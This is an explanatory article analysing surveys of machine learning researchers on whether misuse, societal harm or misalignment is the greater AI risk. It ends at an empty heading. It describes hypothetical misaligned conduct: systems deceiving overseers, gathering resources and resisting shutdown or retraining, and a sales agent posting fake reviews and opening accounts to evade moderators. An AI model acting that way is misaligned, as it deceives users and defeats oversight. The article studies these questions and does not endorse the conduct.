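# Why machine learning researchers rank misuse and societal harms above misalignment

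## What counts as misuse, societal harm and misalignment?

Machine learning researchers, meaning people who publish technical work at machine learning and AI venues, have answered several surveys about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve concern. In the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 86% of respondents said the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. However, two scenarios about AI systems with wrong goals ranked outside the top five. This order is puzzling because many arguments that AI could end in catastrophe centre on wrong goals.

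Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes by using an AI system as a tool. One current example is fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic images, video or audio. Fraudsters increasingly use them, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International in its account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI and its risks.

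Societal harm arises from the wide use of AI without anyone intending it and without the system pursuing a wrong goal. In an example from the same review, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlights, demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is falling, although overall employment may not be.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system whose confident answers hold up when its human overseers check them, even though the system knows they are wrong. Misalignment can have mild or severe effects. The outcome that worries people most is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that is causing harm.

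### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought that this left a great deal out. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong.

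They therefore added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. For AI, they mention displaced workers, markets that tend towards monopoly, the erosion of privacy, and better surveillance of nuclear forces, which could tempt a frightened state to strike first.

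One way to separate the categories is to ask whether changing the behaviour of one person or one system would remove the danger. Stopping a fraudster prevents the fraud, and a more careful engineer might prevent a crash. When the cause is structural, correcting any one individual leaves the level of risk about the same.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to show that something which looks like an accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed brittle computer vision, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress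 a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, warns that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

Misalignment falls under accident in this scheme, since a misaligned system behaves in a way nobody intended. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists takeover by a power-seeking, misaligned AI among "accident risks". The category is an awkward fit because a misaligned system may be very good at doing the wrong thing, whereas the car that misreads the road fails at the task its makers gave it.

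Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, therefore split the old heading in two. They call it a mistake when the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They deliberately use "knowingly" in a broad sense that includes a learned, "instinctive" bias and a system that training has taught to honestly believe that some harmful action is good. Misuse and structural risks bring the total to four areas, which they say can overlap and do not cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

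The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks differently again, with chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It includes loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability problems.

### The agentic premises

Worrying about misuse requires believing only that AI is a powerful tool and that some people are malicious. The worry that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe depends on further assumptions about what advanced AI will be like (the "agentic premises").

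One is that advanced systems will pursue goals over weeks or months, planning, acting, checking the result and acting again, much as someone running a company does. A system that answers a single question and then stops has little room to pursue a goal.

The concern about misalignment also assumes that a system's goals may be wrong, which can happen without carelessness. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, showed respondents a passage on this by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that human values are very hard to pin down, so the objective people give a machine may not match them. He adds that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't constrain those variables,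 and pushing them to the limit may gain a little more of what it does measure. If people care about one of them, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for but not what he wanted.

The last premise is that systems will seek power or resist correction to reach their goals. Suppose one system has the goal of proving a theorem and another has the very different goal of running a bus network. More computing power would help with both, and so would money to buy it. Neither system can achieve its goal if someone switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. So a system with almost any long-range goal has a reason to gather resources and to stay in operation with its goal intact. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument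 doesn't assume that the system fears death or loves power, since Russell's machine acquires resources only "to succeed in its assigned task". The *Summary* of Joseph Carlsmith's essay on existential risk from power-seeking AI adds influence, weapons and greater cognitive resources to the list of useful means.

Instrumental convergence explains why power would be useful to a system with long-range goals, but it doesn't establish that a trained system would seek power. That depends on how far ahead the system plans, whether an easier route to its goal exists, and how well its developers have trained it to accept correction. Someone can therefore think it very likely that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals and still doubt that this will end in disaster.

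### One agent under three headings

Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to maximise sales. A few weeks later, the web is full of fake reviews praising the company's products. Is this misuse, societal harm or misalignment?

If the owner told the agent to write the false reviews, it is misuse, because the agent did what its owner wanted. A less obedient agent would have done less damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that advanced AI raises a real tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

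Now suppose that the owner wanted honest sales and took it for granted that the agent would not lie. The false reviews are then a case of misalignment, and a small model of Russell's argument. The agent can vary the price, the advertising, and the number and content of the reviews. The instruction mentions sales and is silent on truth. If each false review adds even slightly to sales, the agent does best by posting as many as it can. It might also open hundreds of accounts, so that a moderator who closes one of them cannot stop it, which is instrumental convergence on a very modest scale. (If the agent had copied invented testimonials from a database and taken them for genuine, Shah and colleagues would call the result a mistake.)

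Or suppose that a thousand companies run such agents, and that each agent turns a customer's five-star rating into a paragraph of warm praise that the customer never wrote. The customers have agreed to this, the owners regard it as ordinary marketing, and the agents do just what their owners want. But reviews become worthless to everyone who reads them. An owner who stopped would lose sales without improving the web, so the harm is societal and its cause is structural. Even this case could count as misuse, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse broadly enough to include it if one thinks the owners are acting unethically.

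Negligence makes cases even harder to classify. An owner may have suspected that the agent was lying and chosen not to check. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post on existential risk, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Blame does not settle the category either. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, notes in the same discussion that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

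Readers of the reviews see the same false praise regardless of who intended it. One of the eleven scenarios that AI Impacts put to researchers was that AI makes it easy to spread false information. That scenario covers this outcome whatever its cause, so the sales agent fits it in every version of the story, and a researcher who fears misaligned agents has as much reason to rate the scenario highly as one who fears fraudsters. Another scenario, that a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", specifies both a cause and a catastrophic result. Only the agent that lied against its owner's wishes comes close to fitting it, and that agent would have to do vastly more harm.

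Other scenarios change category depending on the definition. AI Impacts asked about biased systems that learn to discriminate in hiring. Most people would call this a societal harm, but a learned bias can count as misalignment in Shah and colleagues' wide sense. AI Impacts also asked about authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their population, which is misuse in the everyday sense. But Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, so a state that uses a surveillance system it built itself would not count, because it is the developer.

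The number of scenarios of each kind also affects which concerns appear at the top. Only two of the eleven scenarios involve wrong goals, so even if researchers had rated both highest, misuse and societal harm would have filled the other three places in the top five. Respondents rated each scenario separately, so a longer or shorter list would not necessarily have changed any single rating, but it would have changed a summary of the "top concerns". If AI Impacts had merged false information with the manipulation of public opinion, and split wrong goals into three scenarios in which systems deceive their overseers, copy themselves or resist shutdown, misalignment would have had more chances to appear near the top.

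A survey's ranking thus depends partly on its categories. The categories probably do not explain all of it, since the scenarios about wrong goals, as worded, also drew less concern than several others. The rest has to be explained by what researchers believe. They may reject the agentic premises and not expect AI systems to have goals of their own in the relevant sense. They may worry most about harms they already know, such as deepfakes. Or they may take misalignment seriously but expect it to matter only later. A single researcher could hold all of these views at once, but the views have different consequences. If timing matters most, concern about misalignment should rise when the question is about a more distant future, while someone who rejects the premises has no reason to change their answer.

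## How do machine learning researchers rank these risks in surveys?

Researchers ranked their concerns in much the same order in the two latest rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% thought so of each of three other scenarios: dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian regimes controlling their populations,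 and growing inequality.

The scenarios about AI with wrong goals came at least 23 percentage points behind all five leading scenarios. A powerful AI with badly set goals drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 46% of respondents, and an AI that causes a catastrophe drew it from 43%. Even so, these shares are large enough that neither danger is a fringe concern in the field.

### Who answers the ESPAI

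The survey had 352 respondents in its first round in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Grace and colleagues found that adding these venues did not noticeably change the opinions reported. The 2024 round drew on the same six venues, so its concern ratings are reasonably comparable with those of 2023.

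The ESPAI invites only researchers who have recently published at one of these venues. A doctoral student with one accepted paper can qualify as easily as the head of a laboratory, and neither needs to know anything about AI safety, economics or politics. The respondents therefore build and study the technology, but only some of them will have thought hard about its dangers.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023. About 10% replied, compared with 15% a year earlier, so the views of those who replied could differ considerably from the views of those who didn't. AI Impacts excluded 472 of the 2,052 replies from its analysis because it had invited those people by mistake.

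Portfolio also reports a warning from AI Impacts that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. Those companies have published less and less at the six venues. This could affect the ranking, since their staff work with the systems that would be the first to show dangerous goals.

The missing group would have to be very large to close the gap, though. Suppose every researcher missing for this reason was seriously concerned about wrong goals and rated everything else just as the respondents did. To raise the share concerned about wrong goals from 46% to 69%, these researchers would have to make up about 43% of the whole field. It is hard to believe that the staff of a few companies make up that much of it. This calculation doesn't account for the far larger number of people who received an invitation and ignored it.

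### What the 2023 and 2024 ratings show

A full ESPAI questionnaire would take too long to answer, so AI Impacts gives some questions to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, 1,345 of the 2,778 participants rated the eleven scenarios. AI Impacts also varied the wording of some questions between respondents. For example, it used four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to its *FAQ* on the method.

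AI Impacts asked how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years. The table compares the five leading scenarios with the two about wrong goals. The percentages combine "substantial" and "extreme" answers.

| Scenario | Kind of harm | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | Depends on the cause | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends | Mostly misuse | 79% | 77% |
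| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | Misuse in the everyday sense | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | Societal harm | 71% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | Misalignment | Outside the top five | 46% |
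| An AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Misalignment | Outside the top five | 43% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. A rough 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 73% who worried in 2023 about dangerous groups, with *n* = 1,345, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points either way. The scenarios at 73%, 73% and 71% are therefore close to a tie, and they are weak evidence that researchers fear authoritarian control more than inequality. False information leads by seven points, more than chance would plausibly produce.

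If about half of the respondents in the 2024 round rated the scenarios, as in 2023, the margin of error for a share of 46% is roughly 3.5 points. Chance could then explain the three-point difference between the two scenarios about wrong goals and the drop from 86% to 83% for false information, but not a gap of 23 points or more.

In 2023, too, researchers found all eleven scenarios troubling, with at least a third seriously concerned about each one, according to AI Impacts' summary. But only six scenarios, including the top five, seriously concerned more than half of respondents. So at least one of the two scenarios about wrong goals seriously concerned no more than half, which puts it more than 20 points behind inequality. The gap in 2024 was therefore not peculiar to that year's sample.

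Over the same period, respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. Concern about AI having the wrong goals still ranked well below the top concerns.

Adding "substantial" and "extreme" answers together gives good evidence of how many researchers share a concern, but poor evidence of how strongly they feel it. Hypothetically, 80% of researchers could call false information a substantial concern and 3% an extreme one, while 16% call wrong goals a substantial concern and 30% an extreme one. The totals would be 83% and 46%, as in 2024, but wrong goals would rank first by a factor of ten if only "extreme" answers were counted. The real answers may look nothing like this, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

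The surveys also show that researchers do not dismiss the scenarios lower down the list. In 2023, 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, as did 72% in 2024. AI Impacts defined this as research mainly aimed at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, and its examples included work on long-term existential risks. Some respondents in 2023 saw a version of the definition with one more example, about reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in support between the two versions (*p* = 0.564), although the added example should have increased support if researchers cared mainly about present-day social harms. This is only weak evidence about priorities, because both versions were broad enough for people with quite different fears to support.

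### The University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 with a different aim. The team first published its findings in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), then focused on risks in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The later paper objects to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters. It singles out the 2023 ESPAI for asking about the probability of extinction and for being run by an organisation focused on existential risk. It argues that such questions reveal little about how varied or uncertain researchers' opinions are.

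This disagreement makes the UCL survey a useful check. If AI Impacts' interest in existential risk shaped its questionnaire, it probably raised reported concern about AI with the wrong goals. O'Donovan and colleagues are openly sceptical of what they call the "AI safety" focus on speculative risks, so any effect of their views would probably have been to lower it. Where the two surveys agree, the survey designers' views are a less likely explanation.

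To find participants, the UCL team collected 43,325 articles on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, all posted on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The articles had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. After the team removed unfinished surveys and those without consent, 4,260 responses remained.

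That is more than any round of the ESPAI surveyed, but the population was broader. Preprints don't have to be accepted by a conference, so the bar for inclusion was lower. The sample also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 23% in industry or the public sector. They came from 92 countries, although the questionnaire was only in English.

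O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. Both this survey and the ESPAI rely on answers from a small minority of those invited.

#### Choosing from a list

In one question, researchers could select several ways AI might harm people's lives. They most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by reduced social interaction.

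The team took this list from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the United Kingdom's statistical agency. The public had chosen the same top three. The two groups parted only at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service. They disagreed far more about the benefits: 87% of researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the public. (The researchers came from all over the world, but when the team looked separately at those in the UK it found no substantial divergence on any major issue.)

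O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, but the two groups agreed on the main harms. This suggests that people don't need technical knowledge to rank disinformation or cybercrime near the top. Researchers may have been better informed when they reached the same answer, but they may also have read the same news as everyone else. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect the course of AI. This applies especially to the leading ESPAI scenarios, because whether deepfakes change how people vote, or whether a dictator can use AI to stay in power, depends at least as much on politics as on machine learning.

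#### Naming one worry

The UCL team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each answer could go in up to three categories.

The most common categories were these:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
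|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing openings |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
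| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Privacy | 4.0% | AI exploiting private information |
| Performance | 4.0% | Invented answers and other limits to accuracy |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Too little, too much or badly designed governance |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
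| Inequality | 3.8% | Unequal distribution of benefits and harms |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that existential risk came in at 3%, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie mainly in how people deploy it. But existential risk is different from misalignment, since an engineered virus could threaten humanity without any AI system having goals of its own. The category closest to misalignment is alignment and control.

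Even combined, the two categories would not put misalignment first. Their total share would be about 7% if no answer fell into both, still less than malicious use alone. The table may also understate the lead of misuse, because the distinction between "malicious use" and "misuse" is slight. One answer that the team placed under "misuse" called AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which most readers would take to mean malice.

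The lower part of the table is quite different from the ESPAI, where about 70% of respondents were seriously concerned about inequality and fewer than half about wrong goals. In the table, 3.8% of answers mention inequality and 4.0% mention alignment and control, a difference well within the margin of error. Concentration of power, another societal harm, is mentioned in 3.9%.

A large majority of UCL's respondents agreed with statements that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others and benefiting some more than others, but hardly any named inequality as their greatest concern. Similarly, the 3% for existential risk counts only the researchers who put that danger first, so it doesn't show how many consider it serious. Portfolio makes this point when it compares the two surveys, saying that a person can think an extreme outcome worth taking seriously while their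 everyday worries are about other problems.

In the ESPAI, respondents seriously concerned about inequality outnumber those seriously concerned about wrong goals by roughly three to two. In the UCL survey, about the same number name each as their main worry. Concern about wrong goals may be less common but rank higher among those who have it. Alternatively, some answers about inequality may have been placed in neighbouring categories, such as jobs, bias or the concentration of power. The samples also differ, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

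### A poll from October 2026

Both of the large surveys took place before 2025. The publication Cybernews ran a much smaller online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026. All 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report.

When Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, including economic upheaval, weaker institutions and concentration of power in a few companies. Alignment problems ranked below both, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

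The poll took place while fears about uncontrollable AI were prominent in the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had recently resigned in public and spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Among respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, more respondents named human malice as the main threat than named alignment.

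The poll had only 103 respondents, of whom 39 chose malicious use and 29 chose structural effects. A difference of ten people could easily be chance, so the poll doesn't firmly establish which of the two ranks higher. For alignment, it shows only that fewer than 29 people chose it. Cybernews also offered structural effects as a single broad answer, and if it had split that answer up, alignment might well have come second.

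### Where the surveys agree and where they cannot

The most consistent result is the high ranking of false information. It comes first in both rounds of the ESPAI, is among the three harms that UCL's respondents selected most often, and is third among the worries they described in their own words. It is also part of the most popular answer in the Cybernews poll. These surveys had different writers, respondents and question formats, so no single questionnaire can explain the result. But some of the people who chose false information may have had misaligned systems in mind, as in the example of the sales agent.

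Deliberate misuse also ranks above misalignment in each survey. In the ESPAI, the scenario about dangerous groups rates at least 23 points above the higher-rated of the two scenarios about wrong goals. In the open answers to UCL's survey, malicious use comes up more than two and a half times as often as alignment and control. Cybernews finds the same order in a much smaller sample.

The evidence on societal harms is less consistent. When researchers rate each danger separately, they express serious concern about inequality much more often than about AI having the wrong goals, but when they have to pick one, they name the two about equally often. Concerns about jobs come up more often, in 7.1% of the open answers to UCL's survey. So whether societal harms rank above misalignment depends on the harm and on whether one counts everyone who worries about it or only those who put it first.

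The percentages cannot be compared directly across surveys. ESPAI respondents rate each scenario separately, so all eleven shares could reach 100%. When respondents must name a single worst danger, they have to pass over the rest, and each share gets smaller as the number of possible answers grows. Two groups of researchers with identical views could therefore produce both the 46% for wrong goals in the ESPAI and the 4.0% for alignment and control in the UCL survey.

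The surveys also cover different periods. AI Impacts specified the next thirty years and Cybernews the next ten, while the UCL team's open question left the period up to respondents. This could affect the ranking if researchers expect misalignment to matter only later.

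## What does a ranking by concern measure?

More researchers say that false information deserves serious concern (83%) than say the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%), but this doesn't establish that they consider false information the greater danger. People can find a scenario concerning because they think it likely, because they think it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish between these reasons.

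A concern rating may also reflect priority, or how much attention a researcher thinks a problem should get now. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts showed some respondents Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objectives. Of those respondents, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher with these views could reasonably report high concern because the problem is important, or modest concern because it is not especially urgent.

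### Likelihood and severity

Suppose one harm has a 95% chance of happening and a size of 1, while another has a 5% chance and a size of 1,000. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so it is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the first and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for the second. By this measure, the second harm is more than fifty times as bad.

More people may call a small, almost certain harm concerning than a larger one that will probably never happen, even if the larger one is worse in expectation. Someone who takes "concerning" to mean "likely to go wrong" will rate the smaller harm higher, while someone who multiplies probability by severity will rate the larger one higher. If most respondents read the word the first way, the smaller harm will come out well ahead in the survey.

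With these sizes, the second harm would have the lower expected value only if its probability were below 0.095%, or about one in a thousand. So researchers who rank by expected harm can put false information above a catastrophe from wrong goals only if they think the catastrophe is extremely unlikely, or that false information is far more damaging than a harm of size 1. The latter view is defensible, because the damage would be enormous if false information left a country unable to hold a fair election or respond to an epidemic.

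Expected harm also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. According to AI Impacts, the people who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Dividing the 5% in the example by a million would reduce the expected harm from 50 to 0.00005, far below that of the smaller harm.

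Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a minuscule chance. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule chance. This is a good reason to take the 5% as a sincere answer, but Grace herself calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable".

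### Broad worry and a divided field

The reported totals count "substantial" and "extreme" answers alike, so they favour dangers that nearly everyone worries about moderately. The table shows how 100 imaginary researchers might rate two dangers.

| Concern | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 35 |
| A little | 15 | 20 |
| Substantial | 70 | 10 |
| Extreme | 10 | 35 |

Danger A ranks above Danger B by 80 to 45. Hardly anyone dismisses Danger A, but only ten people consider it an emergency. The totals don't show that people are divided over Danger B, with 35 extremely concerned and another 35 not concerned at all.

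To compare the two dangers fairly, we would have to decide how much an "extreme" answer should count, and there is no obvious right value. If "a little" gets one point, "substantial" two points and "extreme" *e* points, danger A scores 155 + 10*e* and danger B scores 40 + 35*e*. B then ranks above A if *e* is greater than 4.6, which means extreme concern counts for more than 2.3 times as much as substantial concern.

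Researchers do seem to be divided in this way about the worst outcomes. In 2023 their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. In 2024, across all three versions of the extinction question combined, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, according to Portfolio, while about half gave less than 10%. Concern ratings may not follow the same pattern as probabilities. If they do, the scenarios about wrong goals are more like danger B, and the combined percentage understates how much they worry the most concerned researchers.

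### The puzzle of the control question

AI Impacts also put a narrower version of the extinction question to a different random group. It asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. (A third version kept the general wording but added a time limit.) Grace and colleagues report these results for the two versions without a limit:

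| Cause named in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In both years, researchers gave a higher probability to human extinction caused by an inability to control advanced AI than to human extinction caused by AI advances in any way. These answers are inconsistent. The first event is one case of the second, so it can't be more likely. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for instance by helping terrorists to design a virus.

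No individual researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one version. The 3.2-point difference between the two groups' means in 2023 is unlikely to be luck. The standard deviations were 23 points for the general question and 26 for the one about control, so the standard error of the difference is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The difference is about 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The groups in 2022 were much smaller, and chance alone could plausibly explain that year's 4.8-point difference.

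The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that almost nobody gives an answer like 7%. The median is therefore 5% if 47% of people answer 10% or more, but 10% if slightly more than half do, as 51.4% did on the control question. Mowshowitz thinks the "real" median is about 8%. The same caution applies to the general question, whose median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 while its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

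#### Support theory

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a likely explanation. In this theory, people judge the probability of an event from its description, so two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements. Each description has some support, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(not A) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(not A)).

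A broad description usually brings to mind only some of the ways an event could happen. Naming a cause can remind people of one they had overlooked, or make it easier to imagine. For example, one passenger might put the chance of a late ferry at 10%, while another puts the chance that fog will make it late at 15%, because the first never thought of fog.

Suppose the general question about AI brings to mind one unit of support for a catastrophe and 19 units against. The judged probability is then 1/20, or 5%. If mentioning control doubles the support for a catastrophe and leaves the other side unchanged, the judged probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

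The theory also implies that spelling out the alternatives to an event should make the event seem less likely, because this adds support for the alternatives. Answers to another ESPAI question fit this prediction. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment in the general question, although "extremely bad" is hardly a narrower category.

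Nobody has tested whether support theory explains these respondents' answers. One alternative is that the mention of control changed what they took "disempowerment" to mean. A researcher who reads about human inability to control AI may start to count it as disempowerment if people live comfortably but machines make all the important decisions. That future might not have occurred to someone who had just read the word "extinction". Mowshowitz wonders whether the reminder that people could lose control biased respondents or got them to start thinking about what might happen.

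All of these explanations count against the claim that machine learning researchers dismiss loss of control. Naming a cause raises an estimate only if people find the cause believable. If AI Impacts had asked how likely chess programs were to cause human extinction, the answers would presumably have been close to zero. When it asked about human inability to control advanced AI, just over half of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

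The result doesn't show which of the two estimates is better. Researchers who answered the general question may have guessed too low because they forgot about loss of control, or those who answered the specific one may have guessed too high because one scenario had become vivid. The result also doesn't show that researchers accept all the agentic premises, because humans could lose control even if no AI system had goals of its own. For example, rival armies could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody could follow or stop what was happening.

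### Do the answers contradict one another?

Mowshowitz argues that the 2023 answers make no sense as a whole. He writes that if he thought AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, he would have "extreme" concern about it, and in fact he does. Many researchers gave a probability at least that high, yet as a group they expressed the most concern about deepfakes. One explanation he considers is that people may say something concerns them for social reasons, whatever they expect to happen. Another is that they may have had HLMI in mind when they answered one question and present-day AI when they answered the other.

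The charge of contradiction is weaker than it appears, because a researcher who was extremely concerned about extinction could rate deepfakes the same. In 2024, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 46% were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These could be largely the same people. If so, the researchers Mowshowitz has in mind gave consistent answers, and deepfakes came first because many colleagues who were less worried about extinction were also concerned about deepfakes.

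We can't tell from the totals whether this happened. Mowshowitz asked for future surveys to report which expectations go with which worries. AI Impacts has put anonymised responses to the 2023 survey online, so researchers could already check how people who thought extinction was more likely rated each scenario.

The suggestion about two frames is more plausible. According to AI Impacts, respondents who rated the scenarios did so before the questionnaire had mentioned extinction even as an example, so they had little reason to picture machines that outperform people at everything. Yet the question asked about the next thirty years, and the combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, well within that period. If researchers had applied their own forecasts, they would have been rating harms in a world that was more likely than not to contain HLMI. It is hard to believe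 that deepfakes would have been their leading concern then.

Researchers' forecasts elsewhere in the survey also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The forecast of 2047 for HLMI covers every task, but when Grace and colleagues asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but one of their guesses is that the occupation question changed respondents' overall expectations by making them think through particular jobs first, including surgeon and truck driver. If thinking about the same technology differently can shift a forecast by about seventy years, it could easily change which danger seems most concerning.

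### Scenarios without a mechanism

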